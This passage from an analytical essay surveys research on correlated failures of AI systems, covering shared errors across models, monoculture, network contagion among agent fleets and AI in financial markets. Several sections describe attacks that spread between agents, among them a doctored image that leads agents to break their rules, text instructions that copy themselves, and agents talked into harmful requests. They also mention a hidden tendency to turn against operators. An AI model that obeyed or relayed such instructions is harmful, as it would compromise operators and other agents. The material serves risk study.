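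On the smaller leaderboard, where every question has three wrong options, random choices among them would match a third of the time, but the average pair of models matched 60 percent of the time. On the larger one, where most questions have nine wrong options, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, tended to agree more. More accurate models also tended to agree more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. If models' errors become more alike as the models improve, common exposure could grow even if the number of providers stays the same.

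Random choice is too low a baseline for agreement between models, because some questions are hard for everyone and some wrong answers are tempting. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong, and on some of these every model chose the same wrong answer. Models could agree on a trick question without sharing much else, and a few of the official answers may be wrong.

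In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) try to correct for this. They gave ten sets of test questions to 38 models, including GPT-5.6, and had each model answer every question five times. For each of the 703 pairs of models, they used the other 36 models' mistakes to estimate how tempting the wrong answers were. They then scored the pair's remaining agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is the maximum possible.

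They also measured how similar two models' writing was by how much a compression program could shorten their answers when it processed them together. Excess agreement averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar, which was still above chance. Similarity in the meaning of the answers made almost no difference. The link between different writing and fewer shared mistakes appeared on all ten tests but was statistically clear on only four. Diversity does seem to reduce shared failure, but an organisation can't get it just by buying from two companies.

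Multiple-choice tests can also produce patterns that have nothing to do with shared knowledge. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Beyond overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. When Ali counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in every rotation of the answer options, little shared structure remained. Some of the agreement that Kim and colleagues found may have a similarly trivial cause, but Ali's result doesn't refute theirs because Ali didn't measure how often models choose the same wrong answer.

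Forecasting questions avoid the problem of answer letters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, although that range comes from earlier research rather than from people answering the same questions.

When the correlation is 0.77, asking several models helps little. If three forecasters are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by 53 percent when the correlation is 0.2, but by only 15 percent when it is 0.77. Even with a thousand such models, the reduction could not exceed 23 percent. Nagaraj and Lee found the same kind of limit for fleets.

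On some tasks, models make much more varied mistakes. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined four models' translations from Pali, the language of many early Buddhist texts. Of 150 passages with at least one major error, 132 had a major error in only one model's translation, and none had one in all four. This probably understates the overlap, because the study assessed only translations that an automatic measure had flagged as outliers, which were 278 of the 600 translations of these passages. Still, the finding suggests that results from multiple-choice tests may not apply to everything models do.

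None of these studies measures the chance that many users suffer a serious failure at the same time, which matters most for systemic risk. Two models may share a misconception about tax law for years without causing a joint failure, because their users ask about it on different days. But a sudden event or an attacker could cause the same question to come up for all of them at once. Exam mistakes are also weak evidence about rarer faults, such as the hidden tendency to turn against operators in Christiano's scenario.

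### One good model or many

When all users in a population rely on the same model or very similar ones, researchers call the population a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop. An objection to worrying about monoculture is that a single well-tested model may be safer than many poor ones.

Suppose five companies can either share a well-tested model with a 0.1 percent chance of a serious fault or each use a different, poorer model with a 1 percent chance. They would have ten times as many failures on average with the separate models. The shared model would still be the worse choice if five simultaneous failures did more than ten times as much damage as five separate ones. That seems unlikely for a spelling checker, but it could be true of a model that runs payments or hospital admissions.

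Correlated errors strengthen this objection, because they make diversity less valuable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models got 84.3 percent of the questions right, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. The vote did worse partly because weaker models counted as much as the best one. But if 15 models made errors independently and each was right only 75 percent of the time, their majority would be right about 98 percent of the time, so shared errors probably explain much of the shortfall.

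The best-known argument on the other side is in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), which shows that a group can make worse decisions overall when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate than what any member would otherwise use. This can happen even when the algorithm works as intended and there is no outside shock.

An example much simpler than their model shows how this can happen. Two firms each hire one of three applicants, one of whom is outstanding. A shared algorithm identifies her 80 percent of the time, while each firm's own recruiters identify her 60 percent of the time, independently of the other firm's. If the algorithm or a firm's recruiters miss her, they rank her last. The firms pick in random order. If both use the algorithm, one of them hires her 80 percent of the time. If both use their own recruiters,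 the second firm can still hire her when the first misses her, so she gets a job 84 percent of the time.

Each firm still has a reason to choose the algorithm. If its rival uses recruiters, switching to the algorithm raises a firm's chance of hiring her from 42 to 56 percent. If its rival uses the algorithm, switching raises that chance from 36 to 40 percent. Both firms therefore adopt it and end up with 40 percent each, when they could have had 42 if both had used recruiters. This resembles Schwarcz's tragedy of the commons in banking, since neither firm considers how the loss of an independent judgment hurts the other.

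Kim and colleagues simulated a larger job market with 20 real models, 60 résumés and 30 job descriptions. In one test, 20 firms ranked the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed its top quarter. If the firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. If all the firms had used one model, they would have picked the same quarter and shut out the other 75 percent. Some of the excluded applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, so excluding them was not necessarily a mistake.

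Kim and colleagues then simulated firms that each filled a single vacancy. The firms made their best hires with the newest models from five companies, which were more accurate than a random selection of models but made more similar errors. Among the AI-based methods, hires were worst when all the firms used one randomly chosen model. These results support choosing good models over merely different ones, but they don't show whether everyone should use the single best model, because the simulation did not include that case. Applicants who found jobs did better under monoculture, since the same people got several offers and could choose among them.

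The size of the loss is also in dispute. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much a hiring market can lose when firms follow shared advice or pursue their own interests. It concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets, but leaves the question open for other models. Hiring is a fairly easy test, though, because a firm that overlooks a good applicant usually hires someone else, which is much less serious than having its payment system stop.

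Defenders of a single model can also argue that it is quicker to repair, because the developer can fix it once for everyone. With a hundred separate models, a hundred teams would have to find and fix their own faults, and some might never do so. But a bad update to a single model can also reach everyone at once, as has happened with ordinary software. And a quick repair does little to help after an agent has leaked private data or sent money that nobody can recover.

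Many developers use one model to check another's work. Shared errors are especially harmful here because they can go unnoticed and therefore unrepaired. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one. The effect was often stronger when both models came from the same company. Developers who rely on a second model to catch mistakes should therefore check how often the two models give the same wrong answer. They can often do this with existing leaderboard data.

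## Tracing how a failure spreads through a network

Companies that use the same AI model can fail together even if they have no dealings with each other. When AI agents read each other's messages and build on each other's work, a failure can also spread from one agent to the next. Ecologists, economists and physicists have each worked out when such a failure dies out and when it spreads through most of a network. This depends on the number and strength of the links and on what passes along them.

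### When links make a network unstable

The oldest of these answers is May's condition for ecosystems, under which a large random community is stable only if *m*α² is less than 1, where *m* is the average number of links per species and α is the typical strength of a link. With ten links of strength 0.3, *m*α² is 0.9, and the community settles down after a small disturbance. With twelve links of the same strength, it is 1.08, and small disturbances grow. They also grow with ten links of strength 0.35, which give a value of about 1.23.

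Link strength is squared in May's condition because the effects of random links partly cancel. Some neighbours push a species' numbers up and others push them down, so ten links have about √10, or 3.2, times the effect of one. The community is stable if this effect, √*m* × α, is weaker than each species' own tendency to recover, which May sets at 1. Squaring both sides gives his condition, *m*α² < 1.

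These effects don't cancel out when agents copy each other's mistakes. If every link pushes in the same direction, the effects add up, and the threshold becomes *m* × α = 1. Ten links of strength 0.3 then give 3, far above the threshold, although the same network is stable under May's formula.

### One failed bank and its lenders

Haldane and May model a banking system in which every bank is the same size and has the same number of links. For example, each bank might have assets of 1, with 0.3 lent to other banks (its interbank share, θ) and 0.7 held in external assets such as mortgages. Its capital, γ, might be 0.03.

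A shock then destroys 40 percent of one bank's external assets. The bank loses 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.28, which is far more than its capital, so it fails. In general, a bank fails when *f*(1 − θ) is greater than γ, where *f* is the share of external assets destroyed.

The bank's owners absorb the first 0.03, which leaves a loss of 0.25 for its creditors. If the banks that lent to it bear this loss before its depositors do, five equal lenders lose 0.05 each. That exceeds their capital, so all five fail too. Ten lenders would lose 0.025 each and survive, and nine is the smallest number that would.

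Even with five lenders, the failures stop at six banks. Each lender's losses exceed its capital by 0.02, so it passes a loss of 0.004 to each of its own five lenders. A bank that had lent to all five would lose 0.02 and survive. If every bank had capital of only 0.005, the next round of lenders would lose 0.01 each, and up to 25 more banks would fail.

The system is most fragile when banks lend each other a moderate amount. If the interbank share were 0.05, five lenders could lose at most 0.01 each, and depositors would bear the rest. If it were 0.9, the shock would destroy external assets worth only 0.04, and each lender would lose 0.002.

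### Why more links can make failures rarer but larger

Links between banks spread losses but also dilute them. If 100 of the banks above each borrowed equally from all the others, one failure would cost every other bank about 0.0025, which is easy to absorb. But if the same shock brought down a dozen banks at once, each of the other 88 would lose just over 0.03, and they would all fail. If each bank had only five lenders, the same dozen failures could bring down at most 60 others in the next round.

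Prasanna Gai and Sujit Kapadia described this pattern in an influential 2010 model, which assumed that lenders recover nothing from a failed bank. *Contagion in financial systems* (2017) describes the result as a phase transition, in which links can either absorb shocks or amplify them. When banks have very few links, a failure cannot spread far. Adding links at first makes contagion more likely, but beyond some point it becomes less likely again because each loan is small compared with the lender's capital. However, the review *Fire-Walling Financial Systems Using Network-Based Approaches* (2019) explains that when contagion does occur, which is rare, it can still wipe out most of the system. Economists call such a network "robust yet fragile". A regulator could see it absorb failures for years and still learn little about how it would cope with a worse one.

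Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) found that, in their model, dense connections make the system more stable when shocks are small but more fragile when shocks exceed a certain size.

Gai and Kapadia also gave all banks the same size and linked them at random, whereas real networks have a few very large, heavily connected banks and many small ones. *Heterogeneity, correlations and financial contagion* (2011) tested their model on uneven networks. These were more resilient when a random bank failed but less resilient when the most connected bank did. When the banks' assets also varied in size, contagion became more likely even after a random failure. *Resilience to Contagion in Financial Networks* (2011) similarly found that networks with the same average number of links could amplify a shock to very different degrees. Averages are therefore a poor guide to how far a failure will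 spread, which matters for AI because the simplest formulas for agents use only averages.

### Two networks that depend on each other

Some failures go back and forth between two networks. After a blackout in Italy in 2003, Buldyrev, Parshani, Paul and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled a power grid and a communication network that each need the other to work. *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2017) describes the steps. When a power station fails, the communication node that depends on it fails too. This breaks links in the communication network, which cuts off parts of the power network, and the cycle repeats until nothing more breaks. Only groups that remain connected in both networks keep working.

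A single random network falls apart when its nodes have fewer than one link each on average. For two interdependent networks, Buldyrev and colleagues put the threshold at 2.445. If nodes start with an average of four links, a single network can lose 75 percent of its nodes at random before it falls apart, but an interdependent pair collapses after one of the networks loses about 39 percent. Having a few heavily connected nodes usually protects a single network against random failures but makes an interdependent pair more vulnerable to them.

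Data centres need electricity, and if grid operators rely on AI to manage the supply, the grid and the data centres will depend on each other, much like the data centres and water supply in Kolt and colleagues' example. But the model probably exaggerates the danger, because every node in it fails the moment its partner does. A data centre with diesel generators can keep running for a while, and so can a grid that staff know how to run by hand. The model becomes more relevant to AI as these fallbacks disappear.

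### From loans to messages

A bank's loss is a fixed amount, so each lender bears less of it when there are ten lenders than when there are five. When an AI agent passes on a false claim or a malicious instruction, every recipient gets a full copy, however many there are. Extra links therefore don't give AI agents the main protection they give banks, but they can help in a different way, because an agent that receives information from several others may notice that one of them is wrong.

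Nagaraj and Lee therefore borrow from the study of epidemics. Their central quantity is the branching ratio, the average number of further failures that one failure causes. It equals *cq*, where *c* is the average number of agents that one agent can reach through shared tools, passwords or files, and *q* is the chance that a compromise crosses a given link. If each agent can reach eight others and *q* is 10 percent, the branching ratio is 0.8. One compromised agent then leads to 0.8 more on average, those lead to 0.64 more, and so on. Counting the first agent, the total averages 1/(1 − 0.8), or five agents, however large the fleet is.

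When the branching ratio β is above 1, each round of failures tends to be larger than the last until the outbreak runs short of unaffected agents. If a large outbreak reaches a share *S* of the fleet, affected agents have passed the failure to each agent *βS* times on average. The chance that an agent never received it is *e*^(−*βS*), so *S* = 1 − *e*^(−*βS*).

A compromised agent can also ask other agents to do something harmful. If the request looks authorised, the recipient may carry it out with its own legitimate permissions, so an attacker doesn't need to break into the recipient. Nagaraj and Lee add this channel to the first, which gives a branching ratio of *cq* + *c′p*, where *c′* is the number of agents that each agent can message and *p* is the chance that a recipient complies.

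Suppose each agent can message six others, and each recipient has a 5 percent chance of complying. This adds 0.3 to the branching ratio, raising it from 0.8 to 1.1. A large outbreak would now reach about 18 percent of the fleet, or about 700 agents in a fleet of 4,000, compared with an average of five before. The table compares this case with two that Nagaraj and Lee work through.

| Technical links (*cq*) | Persuasion (*c′p*) | Branching ratio | Reach of a large outbreak |
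|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | No large outbreak; about 5 agents on average |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 18% of the fleet |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 31% of the fleet |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 64% of the fleet |

A company that audited only the technical links would measure 0.8 in every row and conclude that its fleet was safe. Separating the agents' tools and passwords might not help much if the agents could still message each other freely.

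Crossing the threshold doesn't make a large outbreak certain. With a ratio of 1.1, a single compromised agent sets one off only about 18 percent of the time, and otherwise the problem dies out. But common exposure can compromise many agents at once, and contagion then spreads from all of them. If a bad update compromises 1 percent of a large fleet, Nagaraj and Lee's equations imply that contagion would raise this to about 4.5 percent with a ratio of 0.8, and to about 24 percent with a ratio of 1.1.

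The sum *cq* + *c′p* assumes that an agent talked into a harmful action is just as infectious as one that an attacker has broken into, which could easily be wrong. If the persuaded agent can pass on the persuasive message but not the technical attack, the threshold depends on the larger of the two terms instead. In the example, the larger term is 0.8, so the fleet would then stay below the threshold. Nagaraj and Lee think the sum is usually right for agents that share a workspace, where the harmful action may itself be to write something that other agents will read. They don't test this.

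### How groups of agents can fail

Contagion is only one way groups of agents can fail. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures into three kinds, based on the agents' goals and how people want them to behave. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents that people want to compete cooperate instead, for example to keep prices high.

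They also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

- private information that agents withhold or lie about
- network effects
- selection pressures that favour bad behaviour
- unstable dynamics, such as feedback loops
- difficulty in making promises that others can trust
- goals or abilities that belong to a group of agents but to none of its members
- security weaknesses that arise when agents interact

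Hammond and colleagues discuss contagion mainly under network effects. They expect networks of AI agents to be larger, faster and more densely connected than the human networks they replace, partly because software is so easy to copy. The links may also change quickly. Agents might come to prefer dealing with other AI systems, and an update by one developer could connect or disconnect a huge number of agents at once. A branching ratio measured a month earlier might then be out of date.

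### What happens when agents pass on errors

Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment to test how well facts survive repeated rewriting. They had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then repeatedly rewrote each article in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humour, and tried to answer the questions from each new version. Its accuracy fell from about 96 percent at first to less than 60 percent by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6 percent of the remaining correct answers at each step.

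This experiment shows that small losses can add up along a chain, but it provides little evidence about cascades because each version had only one successor, so errors could not branch. It also counts both omissions and false statements as errors, though a humorous rewrite may drop a detail without stating anything false. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones might preserve more.

Deliberate attacks provide more dramatic examples. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation of up to a million agents that could process images, in which a single doctored image led agents to break their rules and pass the image on. The number of steps needed to compromise the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. If the number of compromised agents doubled at every step, for instance, a million agents would take about 20 steps. Other researchers have written text instructions that copy themselves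 from agent to agent, or altered one agent so that it treated false information as knowledge and spread it through a group chat. These experiments show that attacks designed to spread between agents can do so, but ordinary mistakes may spread much less easily.

Even ordinary mistakes create a design problem, because agents need links to correct each other and errors travel along the same links. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) examines mathematically when a fixed number of agents can form a network that is reliable enough and still keeps errors below the threshold. If each neighbour has a one in three chance of taking up an error, *cq* reaches 1 at three links per agent, so a group that needed four links per agent to be reliable would be over the threshold.

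Beliefs, however, may spread by complex contagion, in which a person or agent adopts a belief only after several contacts have. In a simple contagion, such as measles, one contact can be enough. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found a sign of complex contagion among AI agents, whose beliefs spread further in tightly clustered networks than in random ones.

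The branching ratio assumes that each link works independently, which is a problem if agents need to hear a claim from more than one source before accepting it. Suppose each agent needs to hear it from two others. One mistaken agent would then convert nobody, so a test that started with one would put the branching ratio at zero. But two mistaken agents in a close-knit group could convert the rest one by one. Shared memory could make this more likely. As *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, agents may store an unverified claim and use it again later, and repetition can reinforce it.

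### How the layout of the network matters

Several papers from 2026 report that the layout of the links matters a great deal, though they don't all measure the same thing. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, cites work in which systems whose agents all draw on one shared pool of information were the most vulnerable to cascades, while decentralised systems absorbed local errors before they spread. The survey also cites a study in which structured review by other agents reduced ethical violations by 89 percent, so extra links can help if agents use them to check each other.

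*Contagion Networks* (2026) studied three agents running on the same DeepSeek model. In each round, every agent wrote two answers, other agents judged which was better, and the agent that wrote them shifted towards the preferred approach. The paper estimated a counterpart of the branching ratio from how strongly each agent influenced the others. Preferences faded when the agents formed a chain. When each agent could judge both of the others, the estimate was 1.391, and the agents' preferences reinforced each other over 20 rounds, as predicted.

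In a further analysis of 36 combinations of settings, the measure of spread exceeded 1 in all of them for groups of different models and in none for chains of identical models. Nagaraj and Lee expect a mixture of models to slow contagion, because a technical attack on one model often fails on another. They also suspect that persuasion carries over between models more easily, which is consistent with this result. But the comparison may reflect differences other than the mix of models, and the analysis tracked a preference for a certain style of answer, which is much less serious than a failure.

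The effect of a few dominant hubs on a network's safety is harder to judge. Haldane and May note that linking large hubs mainly to small members maximises the number of people an infection reaches. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) reports almost the opposite for AI agents. In its 1,040 simulations and experiments with 22 models from ten companies, hubs suppressed the sudden spread of behaviour through groups. The two findings are compatible if group behaviour needs reinforcement from many members who take part about equally, because hubs make participation unequal. Anyone trying to make a fleet safer would therefore need to know what kind of contagion to expect before deciding whether hubs were a problem.

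### Toy models and policy

Most of this work uses very simple models, which was Neil Johnson's main complaint about Haldane and May in 2011. He argued in *Proposing policy by analogy is risky* that tiny changes to such a model, or changes in what counts as a node, a link or "infectious", can turn a stable result into an unstable one. Everyday experience would not reveal such an error, because even experts may have poor intuitions about the financial system. Johnson therefore wanted rigorous statistical tests against real data before anyone suggested policies, and a measured "health warning" about how far each model could be trusted. He also noted that the members of a market and the links between them can change equally fast, which standard models of food webs and epidemics don't allow for.

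The banks from earlier support his point. In Haldane and May's version, one failure brings down five lenders and then stops. *DebtRank* instead assumes that lenders write down a loan as soon as the borrower weakens, even if it never fails. Whether losses then shrink or grow from one round to the next depends on the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of each bank's loans to other banks, divided by its capital. If the eigenvalue is above 1, even a small shock grows until at least one bank fails. The example banks have lent each other ten times their capital, so if the loans are evenly spread, the eigenvalue is 10. The same balance sheets therefore produce either a short chain of failures or an unstable system, depending on when losses are assumed to pass from borrower to lender.

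In a companion comment, the economist Thomas Lux took a more favourable view. He thought very different systems could behave alike if their members were connected in similar ways, though he did not want regulators to treat banks as predators and prey. He thought economists had missed the importance of these connections by modelling a single typical bank or investor. The few existing studies of lending between banks had already found network structures that researchers knew to be vulnerable. Lux still wanted to go beyond toy models, with data on how complex derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets) change the network and research on how banks choose their connections. Haldane and May called their own models "deliberately oversimplified", so all of them accepted that the models were crude, but they disagreed about how much policy could be based on them in the meantime.

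### Whether the AI models have been tested any better

Finance has made some progress since then. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025) lists many studies that apply this kind of model to real interbank systems, and *DebtRank* used data on 183 European banks. *Systemic stress test model for shared portfolio networks* modelled the institutions that held the government debt of five troubled eurozone countries, and its results closely matched the timeline of the 2010 to 2012 crisis. That match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast, because the model's settings came from data on the same crisis. The model also covers shared investments rather than loans between banks. Data remain a problem because details of who has lent to whom are often confidential, as *Entangling Credit and Funding Shocks in Interbank Markets* notes.

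The AI models have had less testing. Nagaraj and Lee's simulations agree with their formulas almost exactly, but the simulated agents follow the formulas' own assumptions, so this only confirms that the mathematics is right. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracks a single false claim through groups of real agents and records how many adopt it. Even counting errors can be difficult. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) scores them partly against reference material and partly with a language model, which may share the misconceptions of the agents it judges. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes research on the subject as just beginning and explores it through invented scenarios, such as a power grid run by trading agents.

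How much anyone can measure also depends on who runs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the first, one organisation runs every agent, so it could in principle list all the links and test how often errors cross them. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, but none of them controls the whole. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. There, *c* and *c′* may be as hard to find out as private loans between banks, and may change much faster.

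Observing a fleet from outside would not show why agents fail together anyway. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a hidden shared fault, contagion and a tendency to follow others can all produce the same pattern. To tell them apart, someone would have to change who can message whom and see whether the pattern changes. A developer can do this by planting a false claim in a test fleet, rearranging the links and counting the agents that repeat it, whereas bank regulators can't make a bank fail to see which others follow. *Contagion Networks* did a similar test by predicting how three agents would behave in a new arrangement and then trying it. Repeating that test on hundreds of agents, with errors that do real damage, would show whether the threshold helps predict a cascade.

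## Judging speed and coupling, with AI in financial markets as the test case

The branching ratio measures how many failures each failure causes, but not how long that takes. With a ratio of 1.1, it takes about 48 rounds for the number of new failures per round to grow a hundredfold. People have most of a year to notice and respond if each round lasts a week, but less than a minute if each lasts a second.

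### Perrow's two questions

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow proposed asking two questions about any technology. Can its parts interact in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand? Is it tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that nobody can intervene?

A technology can be tightly coupled without having complex interactions, and the reverse is also possible. A dam is tightly coupled, because nobody can stop the flood once the wall gives way, but its parts interact in simple ways. The parts of a university often interact in unexpected ways, but a problem in one department can usually wait until next term. Perrow worried most about technologies with both properties, such as nuclear power stations. He called their accidents "normal" because the design makes them likely to happen eventually, even if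 rarely.

His main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left the valves in their pipes closed. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, then stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested it had closed. All this took less than 15 seconds. The operators then cut back the emergency cooling water because their instruments seemed to show that the reactor had too much.

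Perrow thought controlling such systems posed a dilemma. People on the spot need to be free to improvise when parts interact in unforeseen ways, but tight coupling leaves no time to improvise, so they also need to follow fixed rules set in advance.

Perrow's theory offers no scale for measuring complexity or coupling, so people may classify a system as dangerous only after it has failed. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that even Three Mile Island owed more to poor management than to these properties, and a similar valve had stuck open at another plant eighteen months earlier. Perrow denied that the 2008 financial crisis was a normal accident, because he thought many bankers had knowingly taken the risks that caused it. His questions help identify where people would have no time to intervene, but they don't give the probability of an accident.

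### How selling and hoarding amplify a shock

Financial markets can be tightly coupled even when people do all the trading, because a falling price can force investors to sell. Suppose a group of funds holds assets worth 100, financed with 10 of the funds' own capital and 90 of borrowed money, and lenders let the funds hold at most ten times their capital. If the price drops by 1 percent, the funds lose 1 and have capital of 9. They can now hold only 90, so they have to sell 9. If those sales push the price down by another 0.45 percent, the funds lose about 0.4 more and have to sell a further 3.6.

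Economists call this a fire sale. If each round of losses is 0.4 times the size of the one before, the total loss is the original loss times 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67. This is the same calculation as for the branching ratio, but with money instead of failed agents. At a ratio of 1 or more, the selling would continue until outside buyers stepped in or the funds had nothing left to sell.

Hoarding cash spreads a shock through funding instead of prices. Suppose lenders withdraw 5 units from a bank that has 2 in cash. If the bank uses its cash, it needs to call in 3 from the banks it lends to, so the shortfall shrinks as it passes to them. A frightened bank might keep its cash and call in the full 5. If it also wants to build its reserves, it will call in more than 5, and the shortfall will grow from one bank to the next.

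### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Computers can go through such rounds in seconds. The staffs of the two main American market regulators reconstructed the best-known case in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

Share prices had been falling that day because of worries about European government debt, and few buyers remained for the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a computer program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set the program to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The company's earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours, but this one took about 20 minutes.

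High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. At about 2:41 they started selling, and the price fell 3 percent in four minutes. Their trading also increased the volume, so the program sold faster. Soon they were mostly passing contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Outstanding offers to buy shrank to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7 percent in 15 seconds.

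At 2:45:28 the exchange's system automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to recover.

By then the trouble had spread to individual shares, partly because many automated traders had withdrawn from the market. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60 percent away from the securities' values moments earlier. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The main share indices, already down more than 4 percent on the day, fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

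The exchange disputed the investigators' explanation that the mutual fund's program was to blame. Market manipulation is another possible cause. Navinder Sarao, a British trader who was active on the day of the crash, pleaded guilty in 2016 to manipulating the E-Mini market with orders he intended to cancel. Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) concluded that high-frequency traders hadn't caused the crash but had made it worse.

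If the investigators are right, the answer to both of Perrow's questions is yes. The program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but much of the volume came from traders trying to get rid of the same contracts. Nobody had time to notice the mistake. A five-second pause was still enough to stop the fall because the market was short of willing buyers. It would not have helped an insolvent firm such as Lehman Brothers.

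### What AI adds to the old weaknesses

The programs of 2010 followed fairly simple rules. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, examined what modern AI might add, in a report for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific advisers. They list five known weaknesses of financial systems:

- liquidity mismatch, as when a bank promises instant withdrawals but holds assets it cannot sell quickly
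- common exposure
- interconnectedness
- services that nobody else can replace
- leverage, meaning investment with borrowed money

They then rank eleven features of AI that could worsen these weaknesses, with difficulty of monitoring first. If neither a bank nor its supervisor can work out why a model produces its outputs, they may not notice that the model has taken on too much debt or the same risks as everyone else's. Financial supervisors also lack authority over most of the companies that develop AI.

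The second risk is **concentration**. If most banks rely on a few AI providers, one provider's failure could interrupt services at many banks that have no quick replacement. Sharing a provider also connects the banks through a company that isn't a bank. The third is **model uniformity**, which adds to common exposure. Banks with similar models may buy the same assets and then start a fire sale by trying to sell them at the same time.

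The fourth is **overreliance**. When a model performs well in good years, people can come to take larger risks, such as by borrowing more, and check its advice less carefully. They may also trust it with tasks it has never been shown to do well. The fifth is **speed**. Cecchetti and colleagues expect faster transactions and reactions to amplify booms and busts and to make a harmful process harder to stop. A bank that could meet withdrawals spread over a month might fail if customers made them all in an hour.

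The ranking is a judgment, since no AI-driven financial crisis has yet occurred to test it. A good reason to put monitoring above speed is that regulators can slow a market without understanding it, as the five-second pause showed, but they need to understand it to know that it has become fragile.

### When AI systems have to decide whether to run

In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, the economists Jon Daníelsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that AI could either calm or destabilise the financial system after a shock, depending partly on how severe the shock is. Banks normally pursue profit, but in a crisis they pursue survival, which means selling risky assets and hoarding cash before others do. Whether it makes sense for a bank to do this depends on what everyone else is about to do.

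A simple example shows how AI could either slow a sell-off or speed it up. Suppose a bank can sell an asset now for 95 or wait, in which case it will get 100 if there is no run and 80 if there is. Waiting is better on average as long as the chance of a run is below 25 percent. An AI system that put the chance at 20 percent would hold the asset, or even buy more while it was cheap, which would help stop the fall. At 30 percent it would sell at once. If banks used different models, their estimates might range from 10 to 40 percent, so some would buy what others sold, but with similar models and data, their estimates could all cross 25 percent at the same time.

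Daníelsson and Uthemann expect AI systems to be good at predicting each other's behaviour, so they would reach one of these outcomes quickly. A crisis that used to take days or weeks to develop might take minutes or hours. Central banks have often arranged rescues over weekends, while markets were closed, and they would lose that time.

AI systems also have few crises to learn from. Daníelsson estimates that a typical OECD country has a systemic crisis in about one year out of 43, and each crisis differs from the last. A model might therefore be excellent at ordinary trading and still make bad decisions in a crisis, when they matter most.

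This account assumes that AI systems can act without waiting for people, but many still cannot. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes an October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and another British regulator. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80 percent had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Human approval slows the process, though less if staff approve whatever the agent recommends.

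Bank customers' use of AI could speed up a crisis before banks' own use does. In March 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day without AI agents. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that agents acting for ordinary customers could make bank runs even faster. These agents could cause a run even if each one did what its owner wanted.

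### A model that puts numbers on the danger

In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, Meng and Chen (2026) try to calculate how much AI could amplify losses in financial markets. Their model combines three processes. First, AI-driven investors receive similar signals, so they trade alike. Second, their predictions can be self-fulfilling. For example, if they sell a company's shares because they expect it to weaken, the lower price may make it harder for the company to raise money. The AI systems then learn from data that their own predictions helped create. Third, as people rely on AI, they lose the skill to make independent judgments.

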